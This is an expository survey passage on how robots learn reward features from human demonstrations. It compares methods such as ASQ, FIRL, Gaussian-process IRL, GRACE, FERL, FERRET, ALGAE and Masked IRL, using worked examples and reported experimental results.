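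In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the person's attention to each feature, βᵢ, multiplies that feature's weight:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ), summed over features i.

Only the product of the owner's attention and weight for each feature, βᵢθᵢ, affects her behaviour. A product of −0.1 could equally come from a weight of −0.1 with full attention (β = 1) or a weight of −2 with little attention (β = 0.05). Even the ratios between learned weights are therefore unreliable unless she attended equally to every feature.

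The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), uses variance to detect neglected features. The distance to the laptop should be similar across demonstrations if the demonstrator is controlling it carefully, and should vary widely if not. A feature's variance means little on its own, because features have different units and some naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators attending to each possible subset of the features, and record how much each feature varies when it is attended to and when it is ignored. They fit a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for variances, to the variances in each case.

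ASQ then considers every subset U of features that the real demonstrator might have neglected, and picks the one with the highest probability:

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × product over i of P(σᵢ² | status of feature i under U),

where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i and its status is "neglected" if it is in U and "attended to" otherwise. Multiplying the terms assumes that the variances are independent once each feature's status is known, which the researchers admit is often false. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so the list also has to be short.

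High variance may also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature. For example, people don't usually control their distance to an apple, and a robot that asked about it would waste its owner's time. To reduce this problem, ASQ gives a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) a description of the task and has it judge whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable result. If not, ASQ removes the feature before the variance test. The filter reflects what a typical person would care about, so it could remove a feature that matters only to this owner.

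Low variance can also mislead. If the laptop was always at the far edge of the workspace, every path would pass it at a similar distance, whether or not the owner was thinking about the laptop. The simulations can reveal that the variance is uninformative in that case only if they use the same layout.

Once ASQ has picked a feature, the robot names it, says it is unsure how to handle it, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. Finally, the robot runs a weighted MaxEnt IRL fit in which the original and new demonstrations share one list of weights θ but have different attention levels β. The original demonstrations get a low β on the neglected features and a high β on the others, and the new demonstrations get the reverse. Each feature's weight then comes mainly from the demonstrations in which the person was attending to it.

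### What the questions achieved

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five targeted ones. ASQ generally recovered a better reward than asking about random features did, and nearly matched a version that was told which features had been neglected. ASQ kept its advantage when four irrelevant objects were added to the list, because the language model filtered them out. Neglecting the height above the table did little harm, since paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

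The researchers then ran a study with twelve people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on its current reward, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest, as a fraction of the range of true rewards across all test paths.

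| Before the extra demonstrations | Mean change in score |
|---|---|
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Person watched the robot | −0.016 |

Naming the feature gave a small but statistically significant advantage, while the extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse in the other two conditions. But the researchers applied the special weighting only to the demonstrations that followed an explanation. Without it, these demonstrations scored −0.017, about the same as the other two sets. When the researchers weighted all three sets the same way, the differences were no longer significant.

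Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing what people were attending to, not from better demonstrations. The researchers argue that this benefit still depends on asking the question, because the weighting is justified only if somebody has directed the person's attention. That seems fair, since people who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it was getting wrong, and weighting their demonstrations as though they had focused on the right one would be a guess.

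The explanations changed people's demonstrations, though not always as intended. The average distance to the laptop was 0.378 without guidance and 0.380 with an explanation, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Some people took the request as a cue to show a safe working distance and moved closer, while others stayed as far away as they could. People can't tell from a feature's name alone what the robot needs to learn about it. If someone pooled these demonstrations and ran the variance test again, the wider spread would look like less attention to the laptop.

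The explanations always named the correct feature, so the study is evidence about the question and the weighting. It doesn't test whether the variance method can find the features that real people neglect.

### Choosing between two paths

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot show a person two paths and ask which one they prefer. Asking for more demonstrations would instead make the person repeat a task they have already struggled with.

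Their method starts with a probability distribution over the weights, learned from the demonstrations. For well-demonstrated features, it keeps this distribution. For neglected features, it ignores the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally plausible, within a limit on the overall length of θ. For features the language model classifies as irrelevant, it concentrates the weights near zero. The robot then asks about the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty the most. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the questions focus on them.

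The researchers simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. On average, the method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a kitchen scene where the demonstrations neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

If the variance test wrongly flags a well-demonstrated feature, the method throws away a good estimate, and the robot performs worse until the answers replace that estimate. In simulations with one neglected feature, telling people to focus on that feature helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined. Answers about the laptop alone give no information about how much distance from the laptop matters compared with keeping the cup level.

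In a study with twelve people and ten questions per task, the adjusted starting distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both worked better than using either alone. Explanations also lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Merker and colleagues compared these ratings with those from the earlier study and found that answering questions was much less physically demanding than moving the arm (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. As in the earlier study, the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, but the faulty demonstrations now came from simulated demonstrators.

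### Why a variance test cannot find an absent feature

ASQ and its successor both start with a list of candidate features. The variance test calculates a variance for each feature on the list, and the language model can only remove features from it. If nobody listed the laptop, the test can't calculate a variance for it.

The test may also flag the wrong feature. Over the two rooms, the owner takes the short route 47% of the time and the long one 53%, so the variance of length is 0.249, just below the maximum of 0.25 for these two routes. Length and carpet would both look neglected, and the robot would ask her to demonstrate again while focusing on length. Repeating the demonstration would not add the laptop to the reward.

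A feature with the right name can also measure the wrong thing. In a kitchen test with a real robot arm, Merker and colleagues defined "distance to the stove" as the distance to the centre of the cooktop. A stove is large, so the gripper could pass close to its edge and still get a good score. Asking more questions about that feature would make its weight more precise, but the gripper could still pass just as close to the edge.

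## Selecting or constructing features by search

A designer who suspects that a feature is missing often can't name it. She may still be able to supply many simple measurements, such as the distance to every object in the room, and use an algorithm to select the ones that explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Listing everything the demonstrator might be reacting to is easier than knowing what matters to the demonstrator.

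The algorithm may also have to combine the measurements. Suppose the coffee robot's owner avoids the laptop only when her cup is full. Separate weights on "passes the laptop" and "cup is full" can't express this preference, so the reward needs a feature for the combination, which an algorithm can search for.

### Growing a tree of features

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presented FIRL, an early algorithm of this kind. A person supplies component features, which are simple yes-or-no properties of a state. FIRL then alternates between fitting a reward and building features that can express it.

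1. Start with no reward features.
2. Choose a reward for every state by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The rewards must make the demonstrated actions optimal, and should stay as close as possible to what the current features can express.
3. Fit a regression tree to these rewards. The tree splits the states by one component feature at a time, so that states with similar rewards end up in the same leaf.
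4. Prune the branches that add little accuracy.
5. Turn each leaf into a feature that equals 1 for the states in that leaf and 0 elsewhere, then go back to step 2.

For the owner, the tree might split first on "passes the laptop" and then on "cup is full". One of its leaves is then "passes the laptop with a full cup", the feature she needs. Someone had to list both components, but not their combination. Levine and colleagues note that the learned reward can be used in any environment where the component features are defined.

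Trees are inefficient for expressing preferences that add up. If ten yes-or-no properties each have their own effect on the reward, a weighted sum needs ten weights, but a tree may need 1,024 leaves because each state belongs to exactly one leaf. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim let several combinations of properties apply to the same state. On one test problem, their method needed four features and FIRL needed 21.

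"Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2010) tests FIRL on a simulated highway with many irrelevant component features. One simulated driver, the "lawful" one, drove fast but did not speed in the right-hand lane. The table compares the learned policies with this driver.

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance from the driver's feature averages | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
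| Lawful driver | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Boosted maximum margin, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |

The maximum-margin method mispredicted only slightly more actions than FIRL, but it drove at less than half the right speed. The boosted version, which also builds new features, matched the driver's average speed exactly. But Levine and colleagues found from its videos that it sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which this driver avoided. They suggest that it failed because it compared only the demonstrated path with its own current best path, while FIRL considers every state when it fits the reward.

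FIRL's main weakness is that it assumes the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If the owner takes route B on 80% of her trips and route A on the rest, a reward that makes both choices optimal must score the routes equally, so it doesn't capture her preference for B. When the same researchers later gave FIRL imperfect demonstrations, it built an overly complex reward under which the mistakes were optimal. In an independent comparison, *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013), FIRL did well in a grid world but failed to find a good policy for tic-tac-toe.

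### What a kernel adds

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, went back to a noisily rational demonstrator and replaced the tree with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Here, the inputs are a state's features and the output is its reward. A formula called the kernel defines how similar two states are:

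k(x, y) = v exp(−½ Σ λᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²), summed over features i.

x and y are the two states' feature lists, v sets how widely rewards vary, and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. Suppose one feature is the distance to the laptop in metres, with a relevance of 1. The rewards of two otherwise identical states have a correlation of 0.88 if their distances differ by half a metre, and 0.01 if they differ by three metres. The reward can therefore be quite different near the laptop and far from it. If carpet has a relevance of zero, it has no effect on the reward.

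The method searches for the rewards u at a set of reference states, together with the relevances λ, that maximise

log P(demonstrations | r) + log P(u, λ).

The first term is the likelihood from soft value iteration, with r interpolated from u using the kernel. The second term favours smooth rewards that depend on few features. The reference states are those in the demonstrations, plus some random ones. Using more of them captures more detail, but the computation per step grows with the cube of their number.

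The kernel allows the reward to be nonlinear and features to interact without anyone listing the combinations. But the method loses the convexity that makes ordinary MCE IRL easy to optimise, so a search can stop at a poor solution. The researchers therefore restarted theirs from several random points. A smooth kernel also handles sudden changes badly, such as a rule that applies only within two car lengths of a police car. For these cases, they used a second kernel that stretches a feature's scale around a learned threshold.

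Their main test was the "objectworld", a 32 by 32 grid containing coloured objects. The true reward was positive in cells both within three cells of colour 1 and within two cells of colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero everywhere else. A weighted sum could penalise colour 1 and reward colour 2, but it would then send the agent to isolated objects of colour 2, where the true reward is zero. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian-process reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did. It also did well with up to 12 colours, when nearly all the features were irrelevant.

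Another test used a driver who went as fast as possible but slowed down near police. When all three methods used yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than MaxEnt IRL and FIRL on the training highway. It did much better on new highways. The other two methods had learned rewards that worked on the training highway but depended on the wrong features. A designer who tested only on that highway might not have noticed the problem.

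Levine and colleagues say they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and that MaxEnt IRL should do about as well as their method when somebody already knows good features. The tasks were small simulations, but researchers still use the idea. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* uses a kernel for its more flexible class of rewards and proves that the fitting procedure converges.

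A kernel still can't make up for a missing measurement, because the learned reward depends only on the features supplied.

### Polynomials and moments

A robot's sensors already provide state variables, such as positions and speeds. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) uses these variables, their squares and their pairwise products as candidate features, which gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates for d state variables. For example, a cart balancing a pole has four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), so it has 14 candidates.

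These candidates have a useful statistical meaning. Matching the average of each variable matches the mean of the demonstrator's state distribution. The covariance of two variables is

cov(x, y) = E[xy] − E[x]E[y],

so matching the products as well also matches every variance and covariance. The learned policy then visits states with the same mean and spread as the demonstrator does.

Matching the mean and variance can still miss important differences in behaviour. Suppose the laptop is in the middle of a table, and the owner passes it one metre to the left on half of her trips and one metre to the right on the others. Measured from the laptop, her position has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The most random distribution with that mean and variance is a bell curve centred on the laptop. A robot that follows this distribution passes within 25 centimetres of the laptop's centre on about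 20% of its trips, although she never does. Adding cubes wouldn't help, because the average cube is zero for both. Adding fourth powers would reveal the difference, since their average is 1 for her and 3 for the robot.

The researchers chose among the candidates using the path formula from MaxEnt IRL, in which a trajectory's log-probability is θ·f minus a constant. If a feature has a large weight, its total over a trajectory should therefore vary with the log-probability. They estimated how common each state was in the demonstrations by smoothing the data, and multiplied these probabilities along each trajectory to estimate the trajectory's probability. They ranked the candidates by how strongly their totals correlated with this estimate, kept the best, and learned weights for them with MaxEnt IRL.

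They tested the method on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height. The demonstrations were 100 or 200 runs of a trained agent. The table shows each learned policy's score under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
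| Random candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Picked by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by correlation | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The researchers picked features by hand through trial and error, and still failed on two of the three tasks. On the cart task, the full set of candidate features did much worse than a selection from it. The full set can express every reward that the selection can, so the problem must lie in the fitting. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise and accidental correlations caused it.

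However, the selection step can miss a feature that matters if it never varies. If the owner keeps her cup perfectly level on every trip, its tilt can't correlate with anything, so the method would drop tilt from the list because she is so careful about it. The follow-up paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), reduces this problem by adding runs from a poorly trained agent and labelling them as improbable, which would make a tilted cup stand out.

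The follow-up paper also added products of three variables and moved to simulated walking robots. On a two-legged walker, its reward led to a score of 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features and 4,242 for the expert. A method that learns a neural reward scored 1,856 on the same task. The selected rewards had 10 to 20 weights, while the neural ones had 609.

Users of this method don't have to name any preferences, but they still have to choose the state variables, the highest power and the number of features to keep. None of the experiments used images or human demonstrations.

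### Writing the reward as a program

In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the whole reward as Python code, including any features it needs. The search has three stages.

1. The model reads some demonstrations and writes a set of reward functions that should score demonstrated states highly and states from random behaviour poorly.
2. An evolutionary search improves them. It picks functions with a probability that rises with their score, and asks the model to rewrite each one. The prompt contains the current code, some states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them. The search keeps the best functions and repeats.
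3. An agent trains on the best reward so far. Its runs join the negative examples, because they may have found ways to earn reward without doing the task, and the search starts again.

The score of a reward function r is

f(r) = E[log D(s)] over demonstrated states + E[log(1 − D(s))] over negative states,

where D(s) = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s)).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s, and D estimates the probability that the state came from a demonstration. If π is 0.5, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.94 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.21.

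GRACE searches for a program that separates two sets of states, whereas MCE IRL searches for weights whose policy matches the demonstrator's feature averages. The two aims are related when the negative examples come from the agent's latest policy, because the agent has to behave more like the demonstrator before their states become hard to tell apart. But if the negative examples come from random behaviour, a crude reward may be enough. A program that returns 1 when the coffee is on the desk would perfectly separate the owner's final states from random ones, but it would contain nothing about how she trades off rugs against distance.

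In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions such as "go to the red ball", the researchers used only the original negatives and counted just the last state of each demonstration as positive. With eight demonstrations per task, the learned rewards separated the withheld states perfectly on all 20 levels. Agents trained on these rewards succeeded every time at going to the red ball and opening two doors. GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to recognise demonstrations, succeeded 35% and 37% of the time on these tasks with 2,000 demonstrations.

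Perfect separation didn't always produce a good agent. In a new task that involved finding a key and opening the door of the same colour, agents trained on the GRACE reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on the true reward. On some other levels, agents did better with the GRACE reward than with the true reward, which is given only for success. GRACE's programs can also give partial credit for getting closer to the goal, which makes learning easier.

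The researchers simulated four robots from the MuJoCo benchmark in the Brax physics engine and repeated the cycle ten times with new runs from the agent. The table gives average scores with GPT-4o as the language model, alongside scores for GAIL and AIRL, another method that learns a neural reward.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
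| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

The scores are not comparable with those from the polynomial experiments, which used MuJoCo itself rather than Brax. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. GRACE did relatively badly on the humanoid, which has the most state variables, and the researchers suspect that the language model struggles to reason about long lists of numbers written as text.

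The third test used the clock app on a simulated Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The learned rewards were good enough to train agents on these tasks.

GRACE does not require anyone to write a feature list, but a person still chooses the contents of the state, the prompts, which runs count as negative and how long the search continues. In these tests, the researchers gave the model no description of the environments, though it could draw on what it had already learned about doors, timers and walking robots.

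### Features that only correlate

A longer list of candidate features is more likely to include the right one, but also an irrelevant one that fits the demonstrations just as well.

Suppose a search covers 768 yes-or-no features, the number in the objectworld with 12 colours, and only one affects the owner's choices. Each of the others is present or absent at random in each room she visits. The chance that an irrelevant feature always agrees or always disagrees with the real one is 2 × ½ⁿ after n rooms. About six irrelevant features would still fit perfectly after eight rooms, but probably none after 16. Recording more trips in the same eight rooms wouldn't eliminate any of the six.

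This is why adding the laptop to the candidates might not fix the earlier example. A tree needs only one split to separate routes A and B, and it can split equally well on length, carpet or laptop. A preference for simple rewards doesn't help, because all three explanations are equally simple.

Choi and Kim tested their method in an objectworld where only colours 1 and 2 affected the reward. The method found the right combinations of the two, but it also included colour 3 in two of the four learned features. For a cell near colour 1 and away from colour 2, the learned reward is −18.82 if colour 3 is less than nine cells away and −11.02 if it isn't. The true reward is the same in both cases. An agent using the learned reward might therefore take a detour to avoid objects of colour 3.

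The number of candidate polynomial features grows quickly with the number of state variables. The simulated robot HalfCheetah has 17 state variables, which give 1,139 products of up to three variables, and Baimukashev and colleagues had 150 demonstrations. If none of the candidates mattered, about 57 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance. They used cross-validation to reduce the risk of selecting such features. Cross-validation can remove chance correlations, but not those that hold in every demonstration, like the one between carpet and the laptop.

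The reward that GRACE finds depends heavily on the negative examples. In the phone experiment, these came from other apps, including the calculator and the calendar, so a reward that only checked whether the clock app was open could have separated them from the demonstrations. The timer reward that Sapora and colleagues published goes further and compares the time on the screen with the time in the instruction. The negatives didn't require this check, so the language model's knowledge of what timers are for probably helped produce it.

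That knowledge wasn't always enough. In the two-door task, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In a task about moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes rewarded the agent for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. The researchers say that a suitable negative example, such as a run in which the agent opens the doors in the wrong order, easily fixes these errors. Someone has to supply that example, or the agent has to produce one by chance during training.

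### Reading what the search found

A person who can read the reward may find such errors before an agent exploits them. They can easily notice that colour 3 shouldn't be in a formula, or that a program never checks the order of the doors. This works best when the reader already knows what the reward should contain.

Choi and Kim also applied their method to 500 trips by ten San Francisco taxis. The two largest penalties it learned make sense. The largest, −2.40, was for hard left turns, and the next, −1.98, was essentially for any turn on a highway other than the soft right drivers make to take an exit. The method predicted 48.7% of route distance correctly, compared with 42.8% for MaxEnt IRL using the original features. However, another Bayesian method using the original features reached 46.9%, so the constructed features may account for only about two points of the six-point improvement.

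The taxi weights also penalise roads with limits above 40 mph much more than those with limits of 20 to 30 mph. Choi and Kim explain that the average trip was only 2.27 miles, so fast roads were rarely useful. The formula and its weight don't show whether drivers avoided fast roads for this reason or because they preferred slow ones.

The HalfCheetah reward is harder to read, even though it has only 12 terms. Some are clear, such as a bonus for forward speed. When Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the coefficient on speed, the robot's average speed rose from 0.12 to 0.17, and when they halved it, the average fell to 0.09, although speeds varied a lot within each condition. But another term multiplies one state variable by the square of another, and few people could say whether it belongs there. The true reward was based on distance travelled and motor effort, neither of which was among the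 state variables, so the learned reward had to use substitutes for both. Its totals had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the true reward.

Code is easier to check line by line. GRACE's timer program gives its full reward of 100 as soon as the screen shows the right digits, even if the timer hasn't started, according to a comment in the code. An owner who wanted the timer to run could spot this quickly. A second error is harder to find. When the screen gives the time in words, the program reads the minutes and seconds but ignores any hours before them, so a timer set for one hour and five minutes would earn full reward for a request of five minutes.

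## Letting people teach and correct the features

The coffee robot's owner takes the longer, carpeted route because she doesn't want to spill coffee on her laptop. She could explain this in one sentence, but an algorithm that has only her trips has to distinguish this reason from length, carpet and every other difference between the routes. Several methods therefore ask people about the features directly and use demonstrations mainly to calculate the weights.

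### What demonstrations leave out

In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, Bobu and Peng (2022) argue that people demonstrate a task to show how to do it, not to show which aspects matter. The robot has to work out both the features and their weights from the same demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues point out that if the owner carries a cup around her laptop, the robot might infer that she likes curved paths or that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

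Good demonstrations also leave out the most informative states. The owner never holds a full cup over the keyboard, so her trips contain no example of what she is trying to prevent.

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) think that since people are the ones who judge a robot's behaviour, training should explicitly aim to match people's idea of what matters, as well as teach the task. This only helps if there is a question that people can answer well. Asking people to rate individual states with numbers is a poor choice, because a network would need a great many ratings and people are imprecise when they rate things on a scale.

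### Feature traces

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a method designed by Bobu and colleagues, a person teaches a missing feature by guiding the robot from a state where the feature is strong to a state where it is weak. The recording, called a feature trace, only needs to put states in order of feature strength. To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner puts the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The robot asks for traces when a low β suggests that its features can't explain her correction.

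A small neural network φ then learns to turn the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, into a feature value. It models the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

The left-hand sum covers every pair of states on the same trace, with the earlier state as s. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if φ is 2 higher for the earlier state, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. A slight wobble of the hand therefore has a limited effect.

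Ordering alone would allow the feature's value to fall from 9 to 8 along one trace and from 1 to 0 along another, even if both began above the laptop. The right-hand sum discourages this by comparing the starting states of different traces with each other, and the final states with each other. Each comparison adds least to the loss when the two values are equal, and λ weights these comparisons.

A few traces provide a lot of training data. A trace with 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten of them give 4,650, plus 90 comparisons between starts and ends. The pairs only give an order, so the robot learns that 10 centimetres from the laptop is worse than 20, but not how much worse. The shape of the feature between its two ends therefore depends partly on the network.

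The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, works out how the push would have changed the rest of its path, and updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)),

where Φ holds a path's feature totals and α is a step size. This has the same form as the MaxEnt IRL gradient, with the corrected path in place of the demonstrations and the planned path in place of the model's average. In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues changed only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. If the robot starts with no features, a person can instead teach them one by one and then give a few demonstrations for an ordinary MaxEnt IRL fit.

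### How well people taught

The researchers first taught six features themselves, using a robot arm with seven joints. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach distance to the table or the laptop. A feature that penalised passing above or between two objects needed more, and after ten traces the network had learned only its general shape.

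A designer still had to choose the network's inputs. When it received both positions and orientations, accidental correlations between them made training difficult, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. The designer therefore had to know that keeping a cup upright depends on its orientation.

They then compared FERL with deep MaxEnt IRL, which trains a neural network to compute the reward from the raw state. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. Deep MaxEnt IRL received up to ten full demonstrations and FERL up to ten traces, which were shorter. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001), and it kept improving with more traces. Deep MaxEnt IRL's reward did not consistently improve with more demonstrations and depended heavily on which ones it received. FERL's reward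 also led to better paths (p = 0.0001).

In the 2022 journal version, Bobu and colleagues also had the robot learn everything from scratch. FERL and deep MaxEnt IRL produced equally good paths when the reward depended only on distance to the table, but FERL's paths were better when it depended on two or three features (p = 0.0097). For three features, FERL used 30 traces and 3 demonstrations, or about 1,120 recorded states, while deep MaxEnt IRL used 30 demonstrations, or about 1,920 states.

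Twelve people new to FERL then taught three features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks (p < 0.0001), and the difference from the researchers' own features was not significant (p = 0.0964). When the robot lacked only one feature, these traces still led to a better reward than deep MaxEnt IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But when the robot built the whole reward from their features, FERL had no reliable advantage. Errors in several features seem to have added up, though the comparison favored deep MaxEnt IRL because it had better data.

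The study leaves some doubt about how FERL would work in a home. Eleven of the twelve participants were men, all had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. An expert also provided the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights.

The owner also has to choose her traces carefully. Ten copies of one trace are no more useful than one, so she has to start from different heights and move in different directions. If her laptop moves around, she has to repeat this with the laptop in several places. Each trace must also start where the feature is strongest, which for an upright cup means starting with the cup upside down. Bobu and colleagues add that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for anyone to know how to trace.

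### Moving the laptop and keeping the motion fixed

When the owner drags the arm away from her laptop, she also changes its posture, the length of its path and its distance from the edge of the table. She could care about any of these. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let her change the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while she moves the laptop, until the motion is acceptable.

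In the earlier example, route A had length 1, no carpet and a laptop beside it, and she usually avoided it. Suppose she moves the laptop and is then happy for the robot to take route A. The length and the lack of carpet haven't changed, so neither can explain why she changed her mind. Edits like this can also teach preferences that the robot's movements can't express, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop.

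The method, FERRET, learns features from both kinds of trace. One version, the relational model, describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". In this description, moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left is the same as moving the gripper 20 centimetres to the right. Two other versions use a graph network, which can also represent relations between objects.

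The researchers tested these models and FERL's original network in three situations.

| Situation | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a laptop | Robot moves | All models learned the feature |
| Avoid a laptop | Laptop moves | Only the relational model learned it accurately; the graph models penalised too wide an area |
| Avoid a laptop, ignore the cup beside it | Robot moves | Every model penalised the area around both objects |
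| Avoid a laptop, ignore the cup beside it | Laptop moves | The relational model came close to the true feature; FERL failed |
| Avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup | Robot moves | FERL penalised open and closed cups alike; the graph models came close to the correct answer for a closed cup |

The tests with a cup beside the laptop are the most informative. When the gripper moves away from the laptop, it also moves away from the cup, so more traces of that kind would not show which object matters. Moving only the laptop rules out the cup as an explanation.

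Moving the laptop still leaves some ambiguity, because it also changes the laptop's distance from everything else on the table. The edit also doesn't show whether the owner is protecting this laptop, all electronics or anything expensive. Ngui and colleagues entered the objects' attributes by hand, so their models could not learn a preference about any attribute left out. They also produced the traces themselves. They plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

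### Naming a feature by comparing two paths

Explaining why an object matters is easier with words than with movements. ALGAE, an early language-based method, gets the words from a language model instead of the owner. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a loop with five steps.

1. Start with one feature, the distance to the goal.
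2. Fit its weight to the demonstrations with MaxEnt IRL and plan the best path under the resulting reward.
3. Compare this path with a demonstration, and stop if the two are close enough.
4. Otherwise, show both paths to a language model, describe the task and the scene, and ask which single feature best explains the difference.
5. Have the model write code for that feature, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

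The planned path would run straight over the laptop, while the owner's demonstration curves around it, so the model would probably propose distance to the laptop as a feature. Because the loop adds one feature at a time, it can stop before the list fills with irrelevant ones.

The researchers used GPT-4o. They tested each learned reward in new scenes and scored the resulting path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In three small grid worlds, ALGAE scored between 0.99 and 1.00. The table gives its scores on a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug to new goals.

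| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model writes features and weights | Model writes features only | Reward from raw state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Height above table | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Cup upright | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Distance to person | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Comparing the paths helped with every feature except the distance to the person. The reward learned from the raw state did no better than choosing paths at random, which supports the argument for finding features before weights. ALGAE also did better than the other methods on a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. Peng and colleagues found that cluttered real scenes led the other language-model method to include unnecessary features.

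But ALGAE had help that it wouldn't have in a real home. In the simulations, it decided whether to stop by comparing the two paths on the true features, which it is supposed to find. The prompt for the arm also described the cup as fragile and likely to slip, a strong hint about what might matter. Peng and colleagues accept that ALGAE works only when the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

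### Using an instruction to rule things out

If the owner says "stay away from the laptop" while she demonstrates, her instruction also implies that the rest of the scene is unimportant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses this implication to train a neural reward that doesn't need a feature list. The state in its experiments has 19 numbers, covering the gripper's position and orientation, the positions of a person and a laptop, and the height of the table. A language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0). For this instruction, only the positions of the gripper and the laptop are relevant, so the other 13 numbers are marked irrelevant.

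Training then adds a penalty to the MaxEnt IRL loss:

L = L_IRL + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|, summed over states s and their numbers j,

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with its jth number changed at random. If the reward changes when the person's position does, for instance, the penalty goes up. The reward therefore learns to ignore the person without losing access to that information. Simply deleting the irrelevant numbers worked badly when the language model made mistakes.

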